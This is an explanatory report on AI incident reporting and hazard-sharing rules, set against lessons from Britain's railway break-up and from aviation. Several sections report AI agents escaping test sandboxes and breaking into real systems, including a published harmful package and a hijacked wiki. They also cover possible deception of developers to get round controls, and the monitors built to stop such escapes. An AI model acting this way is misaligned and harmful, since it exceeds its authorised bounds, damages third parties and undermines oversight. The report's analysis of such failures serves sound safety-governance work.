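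Some hazard information did lead to changes at other firms. JFrog learned of a flaw in a product it supplies to others. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic also built new tests from its competitors' accidents, including one that imitates part of the Hugging Face attack. It now tests models with a misconfigured exercise that they cannot solve without leaving the permitted area. Across these tests, Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful package, was the most willing to go out of bounds. In a recreation of a break-in exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

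In this case, the lessons of an incident crossed company boundaries. Anthropic later set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also installed a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to disclose, and both have an interest in appearing careful, but they have let outsiders check some of it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of how the models had behaved. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can continue if both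 sides want. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch needs no such agreement because it can require people to answer its questions.

### Five official responses

The AI Incident Database was an attempt to collect what the whole industry knows. Its founders were inspired by aviation, where investigators publish detailed reports and airlines and manufacturers learn from each other's accidents. Volunteers and editors gather public reports, mostly news articles, of harm or near harm involving AI. From the start of 2023, editors also tagged the companies' official responses, hoping these would supply technical detail that journalists could not.

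*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports, spread over 48 incidents, as responses. The paper found that only five were official responses in which a developer or deployer openly acknowledged what had happened, and none of the five explained what the company had learned or what it would do differently. For example, after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, Microsoft published a blog post that promised improvement but did not say what would change. Most of the other responses were comments extracted by journalists or regulators, or came from someone else, such as a victim or a legislator.

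Some of the indirect comments show firms passing responsibility to others in the supply chain. An algorithm that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the algorithm to their own practice. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running articles by invented authors, blamed a supplier that had assured it that humans wrote them. Widder and Nafus heard similar responses from engineers.

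Richards and colleagues also noticed that when another business built a product on a large technology company's language model and the product caused harm, the database held no response from the technology company. It held several when such a company had both built and deployed the model. This is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of dividing the work among firms, and it suggests that model developers answer less for harm when another firm deploys the model. But the comparison rests on a couple of famous chatbot failures, which attracted far more attention than a typical small firm's product would.

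The overall figures are the opposite of what one would expect if division made companies less answerable. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. With 48 incidents, the gap amounts to about six cases and could easily be chance, and many of the tagged responses did not come from the responsible companies. The researchers' tentative finding that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do seems more useful. Microsoft answered harm to users with a blog post, but opened an official inquiry within a month of one of its systems harming an organisation.

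These figures cannot show how often AI systems fail. The database depends on news coverage, almost all of it in English, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. Only a small fraction of published stories reach the database, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. Such counts measure reporting more than harm, the problem Elvik raised about near misses on the railway.

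The laboratories' own reports have a related bias. Anthropic found its four break-ins, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach, only by reviewing records of old runs. A company that never checks its records will have nothing to disclose, so ranking firms by their reported incidents in 2026 would tend to make the most candid ones look worst. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed its models in their systems, so if Anthropic had said nothing, there would probably have been no news story for anyone to submit.

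## Rules and channels for sharing hazard information about AI

Some governments now require AI companies to track and report serious incidents, so disclosure is no longer entirely voluntary. A case from September 2026 shows how far these rules reach.

Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents spent two months passing messages to one another and left roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, some weeks after its leaders had learned of it. Two days later the European Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but did not say when or under which rule. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that any rule clearly required one, because nobody had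 died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and the wiki posts hardly amounted to serious property damage.

### What Europe requires of model providers

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the shoe shop's refund agent, and another for products built on them. The product rules are strict only for "high-risk" products, such as tools for ranking job applicants. The refund agent is probably not high-risk.

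Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model provider to document what its model can and cannot do, keep the documentation up to date, and share it with firms that build on the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories 14 days to answer those firms' requests for more information. Companies that publish open weights are exempt from the Article 53 requirement unless their model is among the most capable.

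This information flows only one way. Article 53 doesn't require the refund agent's developer to tell the provider that refunds have gone up, or require the provider to warn its other customers when one customer finds a fault. A new weakness should eventually appear in the documentation, but that is a poor way to deliver an urgent warning.

Article 55 of the Act applies to the most capable models, which are classed as carrying "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Signatories of the code promise to report infrastructure disruption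 within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other cases within fifteen.

The wiki fits none of these well. The Next Web pointed out that no deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. OpenAI may have reported anyway because its reputation was suffering, or because the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks that statement mattered because, without it, a company unsure whether it had to report an incident would have strong reason to argue that the incident fell below the threshold.

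The Act does not mention near misses. Hennis finds them in three places in the code, which requires signatories to consider them when identifying risks, reassessing their safety framework and updating their reports on a model. The largest laboratories have therefore promised to learn from their own near misses, but they don't have to report each one to anybody. RSSB's national database, by contrast, records near misses from every railway company.

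How the Act applies to unreleased models is also disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how this applies to a model that escapes a contained test and affects real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about that attack, but its agents used one released model and one unreleased one, and an attack by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case.

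The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The unit that uses these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported. The AI Office supervises only a few model providers rather than a national railway, but the Railway Inspectorate's record at Paddington shows the risk of a regulator having too few people to check more than paperwork.

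### The duties that Europe postponed

The parts of the Act that deal most directly with hazards passing between firms cover high-risk products and do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU strengthened and delayed them.

A recruitment company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. The amended wording (in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires the assistant's original maker to supply technical documentation, give access for testing, and tell the recruitment company about "known limitations and failure modes". Thames Trains needed similar information from Railtrack about signal SN109.

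The duty does not apply if the original maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Large providers write the standard contracts, so they might be able to exempt themselves by adding one sentence.

Another rule in Article 25, which is harder to avoid, requires a company that makes a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must set out what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The rule exempts suppliers of free open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The July amendment also allows regulators to fine firms that break either rule.

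If firms comply, this could let each of them learn what the firms it contracts with directly know about faults. The recruitment company would learn about faults its supplier knows of, but still not about faults that appear only when several firms' parts interact.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which would have suited the Medicare case. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

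Under the EU AI Act, a deployer (the business using the system) must tell the provider about an incident. Under draft guidance from 2025, the deployer would itself have to report the incident if the provider did not respond within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The national authority must notify the Commission. But Article 73 of the Act doesn't require anyone to warn other companies whose products use the same model.

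Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU explains in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The amendment did not change Article 73's start date, but it postponed the classification on which the article depends, so the article appears to have no practical effect yet.

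Under the amendment, supervision also depends on whether the same company develops the model and the product built on it. If so, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. Otherwise, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority generally supervises the product. The national authority can ask the AI Office for help when it can't get information about the model. Even so, companies that split this work will often have different regulators, while a company such as Google, which does both, will more often deal with one.

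### American states and Congress

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed two months later with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

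The deadlines are short, but few incidents qualify. California, New York and Illinois (under a similar law, SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

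The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

They apply this to the Hugging Face attack. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every available means to finish the task. The second condition is arguably met because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy because the attack did limited damage and injured no one, which is far short of mass casualties. They conclude that OpenAI might not have had to report the attack.

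Critics' best objection to the law is that a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or showed a greater risk, until someone investigates. The law therefore requires a report only once the company knows what the report was supposed to reveal. British Rail's old reporting duty had the same flaw, because it covered only signalling failures that had caused accidents.

Arnold and Llerena would lower the reporting threshold and compensate by making reports lighter, for instance with periodic reports that combine and anonymise incidents. They would also give agencies power to investigate, since current laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. They only partly address the risk that an agency receiving hundreds of trivial reports may miss the serious one, as Clifford Hale did at British Rail.

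The table sets out the main duties. The last column gives the date from which each one has practical effect.

| Who must tell | Whom | What | By when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Firms that build on its model | What the model can and can't do | On request, within 14 days under the code | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
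| Original maker of an AI system | Firm that turns it into a high-risk system | Known limitations and failure modes | No fixed deadline | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | National authority or AI Office | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Developer of the largest models | California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
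| Developer of the largest models | New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Only two of the six rows involve one company giving information to another. In the other four, the information goes to a government, which helps other firms only if the government passes it on. Arnold and Llerena note that some states restrict their agencies from sharing what companies tell them about models in internal use. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it, which could be useful if the summary describes their causes as well as their number.

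Congress has not passed a law on sharing hazard information about AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals as they stood in early December. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and stop dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also station government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who worked with several laboratories might notice the same fault in two of them before either reported it. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

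### Channels that firms use by choice

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper draws on an expert workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Gil Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits, and the co-authors come from RAND and elsewhere. The paper declares that some of its other recommendations would help Irregular's business. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong.

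The laboratories already have a private channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is the nearest thing in AI to the railway's shared safety board, but the public can't see what members share or how quickly they act on it. The firms that build products on the members' models, such as the refund agent's developer, were not part of the agreement. In July 2026 it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its records.

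Outside researchers are another channel, and they follow customs borrowed from computer security. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text from its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. They also sent a draft to the makers of the open models they had studied, because those models could leak data too.

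Nothing required them to do so, and many flaws affect several firms' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body that forwards each report to every company affected. That body would do for AI flaws what Davies tried to do for wiring at British Rail. A company could still ignore a report it receives, so recipients would also have to answer each one.

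Government AI institutes can compare models from rival laboratories, while each laboratory can study its rivals' models only from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A laboratory that saw this only in its own models might have taken it for a quirk. The institutes also report faults privately. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the American institute, CAISI, had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But the institutes mostly test by agreement with the companies, and they have no general power to make one company act on what they learned at another.

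Few governments have a settled way of receiving AI incident reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to August 2026 to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report, many of whose authors come from Chinese companies and institutes, states that the assessment is not a ranking. Public information also can't show whether the arrangements work.

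### Why firms hold back

A fault report can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, which its competitors would like to know. Promising secrecy encourages companies to tell a regulator more, but it can also keep the report's lessons from other firms that need them. CIRAS, the railway's confidential reporting service, dealt with a similar conflict by removing names from reports and passing on the substance. This would be harder with AI, because so few companies train leading models that a description of the model might identify its maker.

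Companies also fear what regulators and courts will do with an admission. The code says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which helps but does not prevent an investigation. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

The Commission can hardly ignore agents that break into real companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic are facing investigations partly because they searched their records and published what they found, while a laboratory that never searched would face none. If the fines are large, other companies' lawyers may advise them to look less carefully. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency and late disclosure as a separate offence. Under that test, OpenAI's behaviour in the two most fully described cases, the Hugging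 Face attack and the Medicare breach, would be judged rather differently in one than in the other.

Security is a better reason for silence, because a published description of a flaw helps attackers until somebody fixes it. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

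Here two competitors quickly agreed on a public position about a shared hazard. However, the people who must replace weak ciphers work at thousands of other organisations, and they can't start until someone tells them which ciphers are weak. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because others may make the same discoveries. The usual compromise, telling the people who can fix a flaw before everyone else, works well when one company owns the faulty product but badly when nobody does.

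Antitrust law is the obstacle to sharing hazard information that companies mention most carefully. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the firms' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

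The suit concerns speed, not fault reports. This distinction matters because competition law is strictest about agreements that fix prices or restrict output, and describing how an agent escaped its sandbox does neither. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about AI incidents would take little effort. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

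Antitrust risk arises when laboratories agree on how to respond to a warning. If several of them learn that a training method makes agents look for ways around their restrictions, the sensible response may be for all of them to stop using it until they understand why. But competitors would then be agreeing to hold back a product. British train companies did not have to agree among themselves to adopt the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), because the government made it compulsory. The antitrust risk is therefore a stronger argument for a regulator that can order common precautions than for letting competitors arrange them privately. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reported in August that Google DeepMind's chief executive had called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI.

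### Seven railway functions

AI has parts of most of the functions that Britain's railway bodies took on after Ladbroke Grove.

The clearest gap is that no public body investigates AI incidents solely to find their causes. The AI Office can demand information, but it can also impose fines, so staff who talk to it have the same reason to be cautious as Great Western's staff had before the Southall trial.

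Nobody tracks safety recommendations across the AI industry, largely because nobody issues them. The AI Office can require the company at fault to correct a problem. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that recent incidents were on the agenda for European governments' representatives on the AI Board on 17 September. But nobody asks the other laboratories a year later what they have changed.

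The code of practice tries to settle who is responsible for risk. Each provider must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes these tasks as the part of the commitment most in need of explanation and gives providers a checklist. Such roles might have helped inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. But they apply only within a single company, so they would not have settled whether Anthropic or Irregular should check the test machines.

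In the table, "partial" means a function exists for some firms or some hazards. The ratings are judgements based on the laws and channels described above.

| Railway function | In AI, December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Partial | The EU and California require reports of serious harm, but most near misses and harmless misbehaviour fall outside their rules |
| Confidential reports | Partial | California protects whistleblowers, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025, but no industry-wide service passes workers' concerns between firms as CIRAS does |
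| Investigation without blame | Absent | METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's cooperation; the AI Office investigates in order to enforce the law |
| Common standards | Partial | The EU has a voluntary code for general-purpose models, but the technical standards for high-risk systems are late |
| Funded shared research | Partial | The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund and government institutes pay for some research, but no levy makes every firm contribute |
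| Tracking of recommendations | Absent | Regulators can follow up with the firm at fault, but nobody checks whether other firms have applied the lesson |
| Authority over interfaces | Absent | Article 25 will require written agreements between some firms, but no body can direct a safety project across a whole supply chain |

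## Where the railway comparison holds and where it fails

The three functions that the AI industry lacks entirely today were also missing from Britain's railway when the rail broke at Hatfield in 2000. But the two industries could lack them for different reasons, so the resemblance doesn't show that dividing the work among firms causes the damage.

Few writers have compared AI with railways on this point. *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past* (Wooldridge, 2025) compares the AI boom with the nineteenth-century railway boom, when companies were building a new network rather than dividing an old one. Kemp, in his study of Hatfield, briefly mentions the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, as another case where the people governing a technology may not understand it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies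 lessons to AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and rejects the idea that AI is so new that older safety research doesn't apply.

### The argument in steps

The claim that division erodes safety knowledge depends on five premises:

1. When contracts divide a system, each firm gains by defending its own part, so it investigates and discloses less than safety requires.
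2. Some hazards arise only where the parts meet, and no firm can find them by studying its own part.
3. No firm is paid to understand the whole system.
4. A single owner would have had this knowledge and used it.
5. No body outside the firms makes up for what they lack.

Kemp, Cullen, and Cobbe and colleagues each supply some of these premises, but none sets out the whole argument, so the wording here is a reconstruction. People who blame the break-up of British Rail often leave the last two premises unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

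### Do contracts make firms defensive?

Cullen found that railway companies had become defensive when they investigated accidents. Contracts can also narrow what engineers study. Kemp writes that his own company made a final competitive bid and won the order for the trains that later ran through Hatfield, with two years to deliver and stringent penalties. British Rail's specification didn't mention rail cracking, and he says there were "no prizes" for spending design effort on difficult problems outside it.

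But British Rail placed that order before the break-up. Even the unified railway bought its trains under contract, so the break-up multiplied an existing problem.

Firms in AI supply chains write similar contracts. Large providers use standard terms to disclaim responsibility for what customers build, which Kroll and colleagues treat as one way organisations push responsibility on to whoever uses their products.

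But people also hide bad news inside a single firm. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

A contract doesn't always stop people from giving warnings. Before Challenger's launch in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the rockets were less safe in the cold, but pressure on people at both the contractor and NASA kept the warnings from preventing the launch. Defensiveness therefore doesn't depend on separate ownership, though separate ownership gives people a legal reason for it and removes the common manager who could have overruled them.

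### Hazards where the parts meet

The railway comparison holds best for accidents in which components interact in ways nobody foresaw. Kroll and colleagues draw on a long tradition of safety research which finds that these accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The cracked rails at Hatfield are an example, since track and trains could both comply with the standards and still damage each other.

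The same problem may be harder in AI. A railway engineer can take a wheel off a train and measure it. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison from other researchers, in which a cook can pick a tomato out of a salad but can't take the salt out of a soup. Prompts, filters and models often blend like the soup, so someone who notices that an answer seems wrong may be unable to find which component is responsible, and the fault may lie in the combination.

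Ownership affects who can test the parts together, but it doesn't create these hazards. A firm that owns every part may still not do so. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the system's record on the KC-46, a military tanker it also made, was evidence enough. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody told pilots about, and fatal crashes followed.

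The evidence from AI is also thinner than that from the railway, because it comes mainly from simulations and invented examples. No inquiry with an inspector's powers has yet traced an AI accident to two firms' components that each worked as specified.

### Who is paid to understand the whole?

After the break-up, no railway company had much reason to pay for research on problems that crossed company boundaries. Kemp says that Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, replaced and ground rails more intensively than Railtrack or British Rail had. This took heavy investment in machinery and about three times the previous subsidy. Network Rail did it while other companies still owned the trains, which suggests that money mattered as much as structure.

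Model providers have a stronger commercial reason than any railway company had to study faults that appear across many customers, such as a refund trick tried on dozens of shops.

But even a provider whose contracts let it read customers' conversations doesn't see their consequences. The shop knows whether the shopper really had a faulty pair of boots, but the provider doesn't.

The premise that nobody is paid to understand the whole system is partly false for AI. The provider is paid to understand its model across all its uses, but not how one shop combines it with filters, order records and a payment service. The application developer comes closest to having that job, but it usually can't see inside the model.

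### A baseline that AI never had

The word "erodes" implies that there was something to lose, and AI never had an equivalent of British Rail. The claim about AI therefore has to be the weaker one that safety knowledge forms more slowly, or spreads less far, than it would if one organisation did all the work.

Nobody can observe that organisation, so the weaker claim is harder to test. The railway evidence doesn't help much, because before Clapham British Rail failed to use what it knew, and it had probably never understood the joints that failed at Grayrigg. The premise that a single owner would have had the knowledge and used it is the least secure of the five.

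Knowledge about AI also goes out of date faster. What Derby learned about cracked steel in the 1970s was still true in 2000, but a developer who spends months learning which requests confuse a particular model may find most of that knowledge useless when the provider replaces the model. Losing such knowledge through poor communication between firms therefore matters less than it would on a railway. More general findings, such as the discovery that training can reward agents for looking for ways around their restrictions, stay useful for longer. Firms most need to share these findings, but competition also gives them the most reason to keep them private.

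AI's pace of change also makes the railway's remedies harder to copy. RAIB's report on Grayrigg took 20 months, which was quick by railway standards, and points of the kind it described were still in use all over the network. An AI investigation that took 20 months would probably describe a model the provider had already withdrawn. Kemp concludes from Hatfield that the governance of complex systems has to develop at least as quickly as the systems do. British institutions didn't manage that even for trains, which change far more slowly than AI models.

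### Correcting software from the centre

The biggest difference in AI's favour is that a provider can correct a model on its own servers for every customer who uses it there. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, whereas Railtrack needed months to deal with the worst of its cracked rails. An application developer's product can improve without the developer knowing about the fault.

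Central control spreads mistakes just as fast. Kroll and colleagues mention a badly formatted update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024 and disrupted transport and financial markets. They exaggerate in saying it hit "a large fraction of the world's computers", since Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million, less than 1% of Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but the crashed computers couldn't receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

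A central fix can also stop the harm without anyone learning its cause. If a provider blocks the phrase that shoppers use to get false refunds, the losses stop, but neither the shops nor rival providers find out that agents tend to believe claims about a manager's approval. TPWS was a fix of this kind, and it served railway passengers well. Such fixes are less reliable in AI, because the next version of the trick may use different words.

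### What aviation adds

Flying is safe, as Kemp points out, even though aviation is divided among many companies, so division alone is not enough to destroy safety knowledge. These companies work through shared institutions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. It also works with the industry in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which uses data to identify changing risks and develops precautions that airlines adopt voluntarily. Inspectors then follow up with the airlines.

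According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The FAA, which is describing its own programme, credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the team.

A second scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data from different operators. It began in 2007 with seven airlines and now has agreements with more than 220 operators. Its history includes a change at Denver, where aircraft now approach one runway at a slight angle to reduce collision alerts with aircraft approaching the runway beside it. The divided railway had trouble solving interface problems of this kind. But ASIAS started only a year before the end of the period in which the risk fell by 83%, so it can't explain much of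 the fall.

Aviation therefore shows that a divided industry can be very safe, but not that its shared institutions are the reason, because there was never a unified aviation industry to compare it with.

### The collision over the Potomac

Those institutions were all in place on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB, the American accident investigator, blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failing to review it regularly. It also blamed the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the army's failure to tell its crews how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

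The division of the industry did play a part, because army and airline pilots each lacked something the other group knew. Homendy (2026), the board's chairwoman, reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying along the river's eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft landing on the runway. She adds that three army pilots told investigators they had assumed the published heights kept them clear of airliners. Of four airline pilots interviewed, only one, who had flown in the area for the military, knew the routes in any detail, and two had never heard of them.

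The helicopter crew also missed parts of the controller's warnings. He told them that the airliner was "circling" to another runway, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". Seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button and blocked most of the instruction.

The FAA, however, could have combined the information, because it published the helicopter charts, ran the control tower and had the flight data. From January 2018 to February 2025, those data showed 4,067 occasions when helicopters on two of the routes and aeroplanes came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 when they came within 500 feet. The FAA couldn't produce records of the annual chart reviews that its own rules required. It had also failed to act on concerns from local controllers and helicopter operators, according to the NTSB's *Systemic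 Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

This looks very similar to the case of signal SN109, where people outside Railtrack warned the company that had the record and the power to act. The NTSB lists the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor, below the FAA's own failures. Sharing more data would have helped the pilots, but probably not the FAA, which already had the data and the warnings.

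Shared institutions therefore seem to matter more than who owns what, but only if someone in them must act on the information they collect. British experience is consistent with this. RAIB (2025) credits much of the railway's improved safety to the arrangement of RAIB, ORR and the industry set up after Cullen's inquiry. RAIB is part of that arrangement, so it is not a neutral judge, but an industry with an investigator, a regulator that follows up and a joint standards body can make a stronger case for its safety arrangements than one that only pools data.

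Some of this would be easy to copy. RSSB's Rail Investigation Group brings together track owners and passenger and other train operators to work on matters such as the skills investigators need. A train company manager chairs it, and ORR and RAIB attend as observers. An equivalent for AI could include the laboratories and also application developers, who are not part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement.

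*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that uses incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation to design similar systems for AI. It finds this part of the field quite optimistic but lists reasons for caution, including the opacity of AI models, technology companies' control over them and the possible ambiguity of their safety goals.

The ambiguity may be the hardest of these to overcome. Anyone can count how often two aircraft come within 500 feet, but there is no agreed AI equivalent. Even in aviation, the NTSB has asked the FAA to write an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. It also wants the FAA to notify the parties to a near miss while the data still exist. OpenAI emailed Services Australia twelve weeks after its agent's break-in, which is a good argument for the same rule in AI.

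### Owning more of the chain

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell finished products that run on their own models, and also sell other firms access to those models. If dividing work among firms is the main obstacle to safety knowledge, this integration should help. One company can test the whole product, see both the training data and customer complaints, and change whichever part is easiest, without having to amend a contract first.

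Integration helps most with hazards that arise between components, because somebody has the access and authority to test the components together. It helps much less when a warning gets stuck inside one company, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

Kroll and colleagues' account of Chernobyl is a more extreme example. A single state ran the Soviet nuclear industry and demanded that it build power stations faster. The industry ignored hazards and design flaws in the constant rush. Engineers also made small changes to the reactor's control rods without keeping adequate records.

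The case for splitting AI among many firms starts with outside checks. METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to find an intrusion that its own search had missed. Kroll and colleagues explain why a company can't easily create such a check internally. In experiments, a person assigned to play devil's advocate has little effect if the rest of the team treats the dissent as a formality. A useful critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. An outsider usually has more independence than an employee but less information, and METR's access to Anthropic's files was an attempt to provide both.

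Contracts can also clarify who is responsible, as Railtrack's safety director told Cullen. A shop whose refund agent can run on several providers' models can switch when one model develops a fault. But few products may be that independent, because many application developers rely on the same small group of providers.

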